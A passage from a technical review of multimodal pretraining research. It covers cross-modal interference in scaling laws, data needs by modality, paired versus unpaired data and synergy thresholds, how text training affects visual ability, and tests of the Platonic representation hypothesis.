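For audio, a model with 8.3 billion parameters would have the capacity of one with about 1.5 billion trained on audio alone. Text usually makes up more than a tenth of the mixture, so the modalities that share capacity most heavily are also the ones most harmed by sharing it.

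The effective number of parameters is only a way of expressing the loss, so the 19 percent figure for audio is not the share of experts that audio uses. Khandelwal and colleagues found that in the largest models the router's choices of experts were almost identical for text, images and audio, and every modality used all the experts. The competition therefore seems to take place inside shared experts. By contrast, in Tong and colleagues' model, which had 256 experts per layer, many experts mostly served one modality, and more of them specialised in text than in vision.

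### How reliable the coefficients are

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law on three runs left out of the fit. The first was a new model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 185 billion text tokens and 7.5 billion each of vision and audio. In the other two, they continued training a text-only model of 8.3 billion parameters on mixed data. They predicted the text, vision and audio losses for each run, nine in total. Eight predictions were within 2.6 percent of the measured loss, and five of these were within about 1.1 percent.

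The law failed to accurately predict the text loss of a model that received only 10 billion more text tokens along with 40 billion tokens of images and audio. It predicted a loss of 2.60, but the measured loss was 2.78, an error of 6.7 percent. Text loss had jumped when the new data arrived and did not have time to recover. The formula uses totals, so its prediction does not depend on the order in which the model sees the data.

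These results show that the law predicts losses well, but they are weaker evidence for its individual coefficients. The nine predictions have a correlation of 0.999 with the measurements, but much of that comes from text losses being near 2.5 and vision losses above 6. A 2 percent error in the loss is also larger than the whole effect of vision on text in the first worked example.

A more direct test is to delete part of the law and refit it. The average error grew by 49 percent without the repetition factor and by 38 percent without the capacity coefficients. It did not grow without the transfer coefficients, although the worst single error rose from 2.2 to 2.6 percent. When the researchers fitted the law to the five smaller model sizes and used it to predict results for the largest, the version without transfer was slightly more accurate. One reason may be that 1 − *h* and *h_k* are equal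 in a mixture of two modalities. The capacity and transfer terms then differ only in how they change with model size and data, so either term can easily account for the same damage.

The coefficients also change depending on which runs are included in the fit. The table compares the fit to all six model sizes with four fits that each leave out one of the middle sizes, and with four fits that use only the smallest two, three, four or five sizes.

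| Transfer | All sizes | One size left out (mean ± standard deviation) | Smaller sizes only (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision to text | −0.558 | −0.635 ± 0.245 | −0.584 to −0.037 |
| Text to vision | −0.583 | −0.651 ± 0.088 | −0.966 to −0.291 |
| Vision to audio | −0.795 | −0.798 ± 0.093 | −0.992 to −0.527 |
| Text to audio | −0.102 | −0.411 ± 0.327 | −1.576 to −0.298 |
| Audio to text | +0.146 | +0.009 ± 0.366 | +0.173 to +0.750 |
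| Audio to vision | +0.130 | +0.104 ± 0.231 | +0.017 to +0.167 |

The interference from vision to audio and from text to vision is fairly stable. The effect of vision on text is stable in direction but not in size. If we use −0.277, the value from the fit to the five smaller sizes, the loss of effective text data in the first worked example falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

In another experiment relevant to the same coefficient, they held text at 100 billion tokens and divided another 50 billion between images and audio, ranging from 45 billion for images and 5 billion for audio to an even split. If images interfere with text and audio does not, replacing images with audio should lower the text loss, but it stayed flat. The fitted law implies that the data term should have fallen by about 3 percent, which may be too small a change to detect, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes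 the interference.

### Interference that does not shrink with model size

In both laws, competition for capacity fades as the model grows. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) found harm to text performance that did not fade with model size. They trained language models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on text, then continued training on mixtures of text and captioned images. Their law distinguishes between what the new data contribute to learning and the damage caused by the change in data.

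On the first count, captioned images help. For the text loss, a token of caption data was worth 0.44 text tokens. In the other direction, a text token was worth only 0.013 caption tokens for the loss on captions. On the second count, the new data add a penalty to the text loss that grows with their share *s* of the mixture:

penalty = 0.741 × 0.105*s* / (0.105*s* + 1 − *s*)

The penalty builds up gradually during training, and the formula gives its final level in a model with 300 million parameters. At a caption share of one half, the penalty is 0.07, which raises perplexity by about 7 percent. It hardly changed when Liew and colleagues varied the model size. A larger caption share also lowers the caption loss, but this benefit shrank with the square root of the number of parameters.

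If a larger model does not reduce the penalty, a shortage of parameters is unlikely to be its cause. The captions in this experiment were short descriptions from web pages, very different from the educational web text that the models had learned from, and this shift in writing style may account for much of the penalty. *More Than Seeing* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares matched training data with and without the visual content, using models of 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. The best text loss for a given amount of computation was nearly the same in both cases, while the advantage of visual content on image–text examples grew with computation.

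### How much data each modality needs

Modalities can also compete because they call for different models. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. In the ordinary law, the best split is the point at which moving a little computation from one side to the other no longer lowers the loss. With computation C proportional to N × D, this gives:

N ∝ C^a, with a = β / (α + β)

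D ∝ C^b, with b = α / (α + β)

The two exponents add up to 1. If both are 0.5, the model and the data should grow at the same rate. If *b* is larger, more of any extra computation should go into data.

Tong and colleagues estimated these exponents without fitting the full law. For each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed, then fitted a curve to the losses to find the best size. They then measured how the best size changed with the budget. In dense models, *b* was 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision, so vision needs more data than language.

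The best amount of data grows with the number of parameters, N, as N^(b/a), which is about N^1.13 for language and N^1.70 for vision. The ratio of vision data to language data therefore grows as N^0.57. It would be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at 1 trillion. A developer would have to train the model too little on vision or use far too much computation on language.

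Mixture-of-experts (sparse) models reduced this gap. With 16 times as many experts as each token used, *b* was 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. The relative demand for vision data would then grow as N^0.34, where N is the number of active parameters. It would rise about 5-fold as N grew from 1 billion to 100 billion, and about 10-fold by 1 trillion. The gap narrowed because language's demand for data rose toward vision's, which did not fall. This is presumably because the extra experts supply the capacity that language needs without extra computation, leaving more of the compute budget for data.

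Other groups have not found the same asymmetry. The table lists *a*, the exponent for model size, so a lower value means a greater need for data.

| Study | Model | Language | Vision or image–text data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Dense | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Tong and colleagues | Sparse | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Sparse | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wu and colleagues | Sparse | about 0.65 | 0.69 to 0.62 |

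Wu and colleagues found that the vision figure fell from 0.69 to 0.62 as the ratio of image–text tokens to text tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.3. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) likewise recommends increasing parameters and tokens in proportion. Its models take images as input but produce only text, so their loss is closer to a language loss than the loss of a model that must also generate images.

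Khandelwal and colleagues' models do generate images, so the disagreement with Tong and colleagues needs another explanation. The difference in training objectives is a plausible one. Tong and colleagues use the denoising loss on vectors from a trained image encoder. Khandelwal and colleagues measure how well the model predicts discrete image codes, and their vision loss includes the words of the captions. These two losses may improve at different rates as model size and data increase. Joint training is an unlikely explanation, because under Khandelwal and colleagues' law a fixed mixture multiplies N and D by constants and doesn't change the exponents.

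The groups also count parameters differently. Tong and colleagues use active parameters for sparse models, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues use the total, including the tables that turn tokens into vectors. Those tables make up 45 percent of their smallest model but only 13 percent of their largest, which can distort the exponent for size. Their fit is also uncertain, since the main results give an α of 0.50 for vision but an appendix gives 0.57, which would lower *a* to 0.47. That would make vision slightly data-hungry, but it is still far from 0.36. Their *a* of 0.62 for audio is uncertain too, since an earlier study of dense audio models put it at 0.37.

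Vision's greater need for data is best treated as a property of Tong and colleagues' set-up rather than of images in general, because no group has varied the image format, the loss and the parameter count one at a time. Even with a high exponent for data, images need not make up most of a training mixture. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes a search over mixtures with 10 to 90 percent language, in runs of 1 trillion tokens. The search settled on 70 percent language, and image generation needed comparatively little data of its own when the model also learned from plenty of text and image-understanding examples.

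## What only paired examples can teach

The scaling laws above include the amount of training data in each modality, but not how much of it is paired, meaning that examples from two modalities describe the same thing. A million captioned photographs contain as many images and sentences as a million photographs and a million unrelated sentences. Whether a model learns more from the captioned set depends on the kind of information the task requires.

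### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Suppose a model predicts an answer Y from two inputs, X₁ and X₂. The mutual information I(X₁; Y) measures how much knowing X₁ reduces the uncertainty about Y. Partial information decomposition, which Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) applied to multimodal learning in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, splits what the two inputs together reveal into four parts:

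I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Redundant information (R) is available from either input, unique information (U₁ or U₂) from only one, and synergistic information (S) only from both together. *GeoPID* (2026) uses sarcasm as an example of synergy. When words of praise accompany a scene that contradicts them, a model needs both the words and the scene to recognize the sarcasm.

Each input alone provides R plus its own unique part, so I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁ and I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂. Subtracting both from the total leaves S − R, which doesn't determine S. Liang and colleagues therefore measure S as the difference between the total information in the real data and the smallest total possible in hypothetical data where each input keeps its own relationship to the answer.

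In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) built a task in which all four quantities are known in advance. A network sees four handwritten digits, hears four spoken digits and must give four answers, as in this invented example:

| Position | Seen | Heard | Answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 (the seen digit) | Unique to the image |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 (the heard digit) | Unique to the sound |
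| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 (the same in both) | Redundant |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 (the sum modulo 10) | Synergistic |

The sum modulo 10 is the last digit of the sum, so a sum of 12 gives 2. A network given only the image of the 7 cannot rule out any answer, because each possible spoken digit gives a different answer. Each input alone therefore carries no information about the fourth answer, and all the information is synergistic.

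### Varying the share of pairs

Earlier studies usually added unpaired text to a set of pairs, which changed both the amount of data and the share of it that was paired. Ma and Narayanan varied only the paired share, from none to all, in three settings, keeping the amount of each modality and the number of training steps fixed.

| Setting | Task | Network | Synergistic share of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
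| Digits | The four answers above | Small network trained from scratch | 25% |
| VQA-v2 | Questions about photographs | New layers on top of a frozen CLIP model | about 6% |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | LXMERT, a pretrained image–text model | about 100% |

The share for VQA-v2 is small because models can often guess the answer from the question alone. In NLVR2, models given only the photographs or only the sentence performed at chance.

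Each pair counts as one image and one recording. A set of 64,000 images and 64,000 recordings therefore has 64,000 labelled examples if fully paired and 128,000 if fully unpaired, which favours unpaired data. When a training example lacked a modality, the network received a learned placeholder vector in its place. Every test example had both modalities.

More pairing lowered the loss in all three settings. On VQA-v2, accuracy rose from 37 to 42 percent with the first 4,000 pairs and reached 49 percent with full pairing. Some of this early gain could come from training on the same format as the test. To check this, Ma and Narayanan tested the digit network again with the irrelevant modality removed. More pairing then made no difference to performance on the unique digits and slightly worsened performance on the redundant one. Pairs had helped on these digits only by teaching the network to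 ignore the other input, and about 8,000 pairs were enough for that.

They also kept the number of pairs fixed and added unpaired examples. In a small digit run, 24,000 extra images or recordings lowered the average loss from 1.26 to 1.10 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the losses above). The loss fell on the redundant and unique digits but not on the synergistic ones. Extra unpaired data did not help on NLVR2 either. On VQA-v2, unpaired data helped more when the model had more pairs. Adding 124,000 unpaired questions lowered the loss by 0.92 nats with 128 pairs and by 1.20 nats with 4,000.

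For the fourth digit, this outcome follows from the design of the task. A picture's label is effectively random without the matching recording, so the network could not learn to add from any number of unpaired pictures. We learn more from the experiments about how many pairs the network needs.

### The threshold

Loss usually starts to fall with the first examples. The loss on the synergistic digit instead stayed at chance until the network had enough pairs, and then dropped. Ma and Narayanan describe the threshold as:

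n* = max(n_floor, r / k)

Here *n_floor* is the minimum number of different pairs, *r* is the minimum number of exposures to pairs, counting repeats, and *k* is the number of passes over the data. The estimated minimums are about 2,900 different pairs and 40,000 exposures.

These numbers do not hold even across the paper's own digit experiments. With 32,000 examples per modality and 40 passes, the formula gives a threshold of 2,900 pairs, but the standard network first beat chance at 32,000 pairs, a transformer at 24,000 and a simpler network at 16,000. The threshold also fell when the synergistic digit made up more of the loss. In NLVR2, the threshold varied from run to run, with a median of about 2,550 pairs. In the fitted distribution, about two-thirds of runs fall between 1,000 and 6,600 pairs.

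VQA-v2 showed no such threshold, but synergy makes up so little of its loss that a threshold could be hard to detect. The delay may also be specific to tasks where partial progress does not improve the prediction. Recognising the seen digit perfectly does not make the predicted sum more accurate until the network can also recognise the heard digit and combine the two.

The order of the data also mattered. When all the pairs came at the start, the digit network learned the sum but forgot it by the end of training. When the pairs came at the end, the synergistic loss fell by only 0.15 nats, compared with 0.60 when paired and unpaired examples were mixed throughout.

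### A law with four channels

Ma and Narayanan's scaling law keeps the usual terms for irreducible loss and model size but splits the data term into four:

L = E + A / N^α + L_R + L_U1 + L_U2 + L_S

The redundant loss L_R falls with data from either modality, and each unique loss falls with data from its own modality. The synergistic loss L_S depends only on the number of pairs, n_p. In the versions of the law that include the threshold, it is:

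L_S = B_S / (1 + (n_p / n*)^γ)

B_S is the synergistic loss without any pairs, and γ sets how sharply that loss falls as pairs are added. If n* is 3,000 and γ is 4 (an invented value), 1,500 pairs leave 94 percent of the loss, 3,000 leave half and 6,000 leave 6 percent. Some versions also count unpaired examples while pairs are scarce, but give them less weight than pairs.

To test the law, the researchers fitted it to runs in which less than half of the data was paired and predicted the loss at full pairing. The best version had an average error of 3.2 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for the best extension of a published law, Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula with an added pairing term. Most of this gap comes from the artificial digit task, where the errors were 3.3 and 20.4 percent, while on VQA-v2 they were 3.5 and 5.0 percent. The best version was also selected from 16 and has 12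 fitted constants, compared with 8 for the extended formula. When the researchers used smaller datasets to predict the loss on larger ones, the errors were closer, at 4.5 and 5.1 percent.

The threshold and the discount account for most of the improvement. The four versions with both had errors of 3.2 to 4.7 percent at full pairing, compared with 5.5 to 11.1 percent for the other twelve.

The law also gives an estimate of how many pairs to buy. If a pair costs two or three times as much as unpaired data, the best mixture for digits and VQA-v2 is well short of fully paired. For NLVR2, buying only pairs is always worthwhile.

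### Do the results apply to large models?

If these results hold generally, adding more unpaired data from each modality cannot by itself produce skills that need both. But a large model may acquire such a skill without paired examples. It could learn to recognise digits in pictures and in sound, learn addition from text, and then combine these abilities. The digit network did not have this option because it had no text to learn addition from.

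Moseley, Reza and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach in *MSP*. They trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions about sound and video without showing it real sound paired with matching pictures. Instead, they paired each modality with text, and the model wrote a plausible description of the missing modality, which a text encoder and a linear map converted into a stand-in vector. The model answered 85.6 percent of questions correctly on AVQA and 65.7 percent on MUSIC-AVQA, two tests of audio-visual understanding. However, replacing the sound with an uninformative placeholder lowered these scores only to 81.5 and 60.5 percent, so most of the correct answers did not require combining sound and video. On OmniBench, which combines sound, images and text, the best version scored 43.3 percent, while Qwen2.5-Omni, which trained on paired data, scored 56.1 percent.

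This method replaces sound–video pairs with sound–text and video–text pairs, so text connects sound and video. In *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) analyse when examples that pair two modalities can replace examples containing all of them, and use the approach to add touch and 3D shapes to existing models.

Unpaired data can also prepare a model to learn from pairs. In *Unsupervised Vision-and-Language Pre-training Without Parallel Images and Captions*, Li, You and colleagues (2020) pretrained one transformer on images and text without telling it which belonged together, then trained it further on paired examples from NLVR2. It reached 68.9 percent accuracy, compared with 52.7 percent without the unpaired stage and 73.5 percent with paired pretraining. Ma and Narayanan treat NLVR2 as purely synergistic, yet unpaired data provided most of the benefit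 of paired pretraining. Their law doesn't account for this benefit because its synergistic loss depends only on the number of pairs.

The two results are compatible if unpaired pretraining builds features that a model can later learn to combine by training on pairs. Ma and Narayanan's NLVR2 model, LXMERT, had already trained on matched images and text, as had CLIP, which they used for VQA-v2. The 2,550 pairs in NLVR2 are therefore the number needed to adapt such a model, and a network starting from random weights would probably need many more.

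They did not test generative pretraining, in which the pairing itself provides the training signal. A captioning model predicts each word from the image and the preceding words, so it is trained to combine them without a separate label. But many captions mostly repeat what the picture shows.

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) measured synergy in the predictions of 26 models. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed negligible while the model learned from captions and rose once training moved to questions and instructions about images. This suggests that pairs alone are not enough and that the task must require both inputs. But the caption stage trained only the small component that connects the image encoder to the language model, so the increase could also come from training the language model. The method works only for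 multiple-choice questions, and its estimates are approximate because it replaces the missing modality with noise.

### What unpaired data can improve

Even where unpaired data cannot teach a model to combine modalities, it can make the model better at one of them. Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, give a mathematical reason. They treat each image and each text as a noisy linear measurement of some shared hidden quantities, plus others that affect only that modality. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine such quantities, and for independent samples it adds up:

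I(images and text) = I(images) + I(text)

If the images provide 100 units of information about a shared quantity and unpaired texts provide another 50, the variance of the best estimate falls from 1/100 to 1/150. If the images provide no information about some quantity, adding a text can help more than adding another image, even for an image task. The proof takes as given how each sample depends on the hidden quantities, whereas a neural network has to learn this.

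In the experiments, one shared network processed images and text alternately. Across nine image-classification datasets, adding text raised average accuracy from 81.5 to 84.0 percent when the whole image model was trained. With one labelled image per class and a frozen image encoder, average accuracy rose from 45.5 to 51.4 percent. Text unrelated to the images did not help. The texts that helped described the same classes as the images and carried the same labels, so they were matched to the images by class, though not to individual images. Without labels, the gains on eight datasets were smaller, ranging from 0.4 to 3.6 points. Images and text also improved sound classification, but Gupta and colleagues did not show a benefit for text tasks. Evidence of that benefit comes from generative pretraining, where Tong and colleagues found that adding raw video without captions slightly improved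 perplexity on web text.

Images and texts can even be roughly matched without any paired data. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) grouped the vectors from separately trained image and text encoders into clusters, matched clusters with similar distances between them, and then rotated one set of vectors onto the other. Their error measure is the share of candidates that rank closer than the true match, so random matching gives 0.5 and perfect matching gives 0. The average error was 0.154, compared with 0.0006 for a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs. The method recovered the broad type of scene but often missed details, and adding a few pairs helped it capture them.

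Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) reduced the average error further in *From Pairwise to Collective*, from 0.146 to 0.0099, by aligning many image and text encoders together. This matching relies on information that the image and text share, so it does not show that a model can learn synergistic tasks without pairs. It also works only when the two encoders arrange their concepts similarly, which Schnaus and colleagues could not reliably determine from unpaired data alone.

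## What text training gives to vision, and whether the two share a representation

The texts that improved Gupta and colleagues' image classifiers described the same classes as the images. Most pretraining text comes from web pages on every subject and rarely describes a picture in the training set. Large generative models still get better at visual tasks when they also train on this text. They may learn about the visible world from it, or they may only improve at the language skills that most visual tests also require.

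### Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data

One experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* keeps visual data at 50 billion tokens and adds 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of web text. Each model starts pretraining from random weights, then trains on the same seven million instruction examples before answering questions from 16 benchmarks. Scores in all four groups of benchmarks rose steadily with the amount of text. The largest relative gains were on questions that need outside knowledge, such as science problems with diagrams, and on reading text and charts. Generated pictures also matched their prompts better.

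Better language ability could explain much of this. Without added text, a model learns language only from captions and instruction examples, so it would struggle with a science question even if it processed the diagram well. Tong and colleagues found that adding text also improved image generation when they varied the text and image budgets, and they offer a similar explanation. The image generation benchmarks use written prompts, which a model with better language ability should follow more closely.

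That explanation does not cover images generated without a prompt. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the denoising loss for these images also fell as text increased, so text improved something about how the model processes images. The gains in understanding and prompted generation also appeared when the model took raw pixels as input, so they do not depend on the default image encoder, which had already been trained on captions.

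Text can help even when it replaces visual data. The runs below come from the same paper's search over data mixtures, which settled on 70 percent text. Half of the visual data was for image understanding and half was for image generation.

| Share of text | Visual tokens | Average score on visual questions | GenEval (image generation) | Denoising loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 billion | 32.7 | 0.148 | 0.298 |
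| 30% | 700 billion | 35.0 | 0.183 | 0.283 |
| 50% | 500 billion | 37.0 | 0.219 | 0.280 |
| 70% | 300 billion | 38.1 | 0.219 | 0.300 |
| 90% | 100 billion | 35.8 | 0.204 | 0.289 |

The model with 70 percent text had a third as much visual data as the model with 10 percent text, yet it scored over five points higher on visual questions. The denoising loss shows no clear trend. Each row comes from a single run, and scores at neighbouring mixtures often differ by a point or two, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

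Tong and colleagues compared joint models with models trained only to generate images, at 10²¹ arithmetic operations. In dense models, joint training raised the score for matching detailed prompts from 0.598 to 0.622. It also lowered FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 41.5 to 39.3. In mixture-of-experts models, FID fell less, from 39.8 to 39.2.

These gains seem to conflict with Khandelwal and colleagues' estimate that text interferes with vision overall. A likely reason is the architecture, since text and images shared experts in their largest models but had separate feed-forward layers in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*. The two groups also measured different losses, so the architecture may not fully explain the conflict.

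### General data or more practice on the task

A model can get better at answering questions about images when other data replaces most of its visual question-answering data. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of visual questions and answers. They trained others on 20 billion tokens of visual questions and answers and 80 billion tokens of either web text, unlabelled video or captioned images. All the mixtures gave higher accuracy than the 100 billion tokens of questions and answers.

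Repetition may account for part of this result. If the questions came from the seven million instruction examples that the team uses elsewhere, 100 billion tokens would be about 14,000 per example. An image takes up only 256 tokens, so the model would have seen each example many times. Khandelwal and colleagues' estimates suggest that later passes over image data add little. The experiment would then show that fresh general data are better than repeated questions, but 80 billion tokens of new questions might have been better still.

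Nor was the benefit specific to language, because unlabelled video improved accuracy too.

### Text without meaning

If text helps with images by describing the world, meaningless text should not help. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports a test of this with 50 billion tokens of images, mostly used for generation without prompts, and 50 billion tokens of text. The text was ordinary web pages, random strings of letters, or "words" made of a single letter repeated a few times.

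All three lowered the image loss compared with training on images alone, and the repeated letters lowered it most, by 0.0153 for generation with prompts and 0.0168 for generation without them. In a version that used raw pixels, repeated letters lowered these losses by 2.2 and 2.8 percent.

The paper's explanation is that simple text uses less of the network's capacity, which leaves more for images. This could explain why repeated letters help more than web text, but not why they help more than no text at all. Perhaps even trivial text trains the shared attention layers in operations useful for any sequence, such as finding a matching token. Whatever the cause, a lower image loss after adding text does not show that the model has learned about the visible world from language. Showing that would require experiments that vary the content of the text and test what the model can do with images.

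### Reasoning and perception

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, ran more than 100 such experiments. They trained language models on different kinds of text, then attached the same image encoder to each. They adapted every model in the same way, using one million captioned images and then 3.5 million instruction examples, two million of which included images. Since only the text varied, differences in the final visual scores must come from the text. The paper calls the language model's contribution a visual prior.

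Their standard language model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. They first trained 16 of these models, each on a single source such as code, law, food or web pages. The best models scored above 42 percent on the "vision-centric" benchmarks, which cover counting, spatial relations and depth. These models had trained on code, mathematics and academic writing, or on subjects with a lot of visual description, such as art and food.

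The team then used a larger language model to label passages as reasoning (code, mathematics or science) or as visual description, and varied the share of each from 0 to 100 percent. More reasoning text improved the visual scores until it made up about 75 percent of the mixture. A little visual description was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. In a search over 24 mixtures, the best had about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description. It averaged 32.7 percent, only 2 percentage points more than the worst.

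Han and colleagues divide the visual prior into two parts. The reasoning prior comes from code, mathematics and science, and helps the model solve multi-step problems. The perception prior helps it recognise what is in a picture. This second prior has no single source, but varied web text improved it most, especially for noticing small objects.

The paper gives evidence for this division. Across 105 models, scores on general image questions correlated with scores on reading text and charts (0.37), and scores on knowledge questions correlated with vision-centric scores (0.33). Scores in one pair had close to zero or slightly negative correlations with scores in the other. When the team replaced the image encoder with either of two others, reasoning text still improved the tasks that need reasoning, but its effect on perception tasks depended on the encoder.

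Removing instruction examples about perception also lowered scores more than removing those about reasoning, particularly on perception. This comparison is less informative because there were three times as many perception examples (1.8 million against 0.6 million).

The largest experiment does not fit the division well. Han and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The first used the best mixture for language tasks, in which about 33 percent of the text was reasoning. The second used a compromise between language and vision, in which 52 percent was reasoning.

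| Benchmarks | 33% reasoning text | 52% reasoning text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image questions | 46.9 | 49.6 | 2.7 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.5 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Knowledge questions | 28.4 | 29.0 | 0.7 |
| Vision-centric questions | 46.3 | 46.6 | 0.3 |

The last two rows improved least, but they should have improved most if reasoning text mainly built a reasoning prior. The second model was also the better language model, with a perplexity of 7.5 against 8.7, which may have helped it on every kind of question.

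The team also asked their smaller models to explain their answers to visual questions and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code-reasoning text rose from 0 to 100 percent, sound explanations rose from 4.5 to 9.5 percent of the total, and the average explanation grew from 8 to 53 words. Training on code therefore changed how the models wrote about pictures, but most of their explanations were still unsound.

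These experiments show that the choice of text affects later visual performance even when pretraining includes no images, but they do not show how. One proposal is that language models and vision models come to represent the world in the same way.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their representations (the vectors they compute for their inputs) converge on a common model of the world, whichever modality they learn from. The hypothesis compares text and images to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all the prisoners see of the outside world, and from which a good enough model could infer that world using either kind.

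Huh and colleagues argued that vision and language models could converge because the same world produces images and text. Dogs and leads, for example, appear together in photographs and in sentences, so a network that learns which things occur together could arrive at a similar arrangement from either source. Huh and colleagues also gave reasons to expect more convergence at larger scale. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and a large network is more likely to find one that works for many. The argument works best if every image corresponds to exactly one text that contains the same information. They recognised that real captions do not meet this condition and that this would limit convergence.

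To measure similarity, they used a score based on nearest neighbours. Take a collection of captioned photographs, and give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item *i*, find the *k* items whose vectors are closest in each model, and count how many appear on both lists:

score(*i*) = |N_vision(*i*) ∩ N_language(*i*)| / *k*

Suppose *k* is 3 and the item is a dog on a beach. The vision model's nearest items are a dog in snow, a wolf and a horse on a beach. The language model's are a dog in snow, a wolf and a cat on a sofa. Two of the three match, so the item's score is 0.67. The overall score is the average across all items. Because the measure compares only lists of items, it works even if the two models use vectors of different lengths.

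Huh and colleagues took 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia and compared each caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model with the matching image's 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model. They found that more capable language models had more neighbours in common with vision models.

### Larger collections of images

With only 1,024 items, two models may agree because the collection offers few alternatives. If the collection contains only two cars, both models will place them near each other. In a larger collection, the vision model's closest match for a car might be one photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption that names the same make.

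In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items as queries and searching for their neighbours in larger collections. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, with the language model OpenLLaMA. The score was 0.135 in the original collection, or about 1.4 shared neighbours out of 10, and fell to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. That is still far above chance, but the two models' neighbour lists hardly overlap. Pairs of models from the same modality kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop isn't an inevitable result of adding items.

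When *k* was set to 1 percent of the collection, the agreement between vision and language stayed about the same at every collection size. In a collection of 15 million, however, that gives each item 150,000 neighbours, so the score measures agreement about broad categories. The tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models also depended on *k*. It disappeared among a million items with *k* at 10 and returned with *k* at 1 percent.

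Koepke and colleagues also extended the original test to 55 language models. Among recent models, higher scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks no longer came with greater similarity to vision models. The trend partly continued when the researchers instead measured capability by how well the models predict text.

Poor captions could cause some of the disagreement, so the team wrote longer ones for images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Agreement improved but levelled off once captions reached 100 to 250 words. The team then used a rank correlation to compare all the distances between items in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. Agreement between vision and language was only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two vision models.

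Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and vision models share broad categories but organise the details differently. However, when they compared distances only among images of the same class, which differ just in detail, agreement between text and vision models was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement between vision models. This percentage is higher than the one for all images together, so the two must agree on some of the detail.

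### Correcting for the size of the model

Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to learning. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. Larger models use longer vectors, and some measures give longer vectors higher scores even when the vectors are random. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which improves by chance as the number of comparisons grows.

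Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, and to repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. After hundreds of shuffles, they take the score *c* that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score:

corrected score = max(0, (score − *c*) / (1 − *c*))

For example, suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a *c* of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a *c* of 0.34 (invented numbers). The corrected scores are 0.125 and 0.09, so the large model's apparent advantage was due to chance.

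Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' 1,024 items. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the complete table of similarities between items in one model with the table in the other. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

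They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. Even among close neighbours, the distances differed between models.

Koepke and colleagues object that these neighbourhoods are not local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1 percent of the collection, and in their tests, comparing neighbours at that scale measures agreement about broad categories. The correction removes the effects of model size but not those of the small number of items.

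### Shared neighbours and shared distances

The two measures that Gröger and colleagues compare differ in two ways. The neighbour score covers small regions and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and uses numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by adding a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances.

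For each pair of models, they build a minimum spanning tree from each model's vectors. Each tree joins all 1,024 items with 1,023 links whose total length is as small as possible. They then measure the share of links that appear in both trees. After the same correction, this score also rose with the capability of the models, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.97. So the models' convergence on which items belong together extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

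They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / *τ*)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. The second column of the table shows the weight the formula gives to a link whose lengths differ by 10 percent.

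| *τ* | Weight at a 10 percent difference | Neighbour score that remains | Spanning-tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
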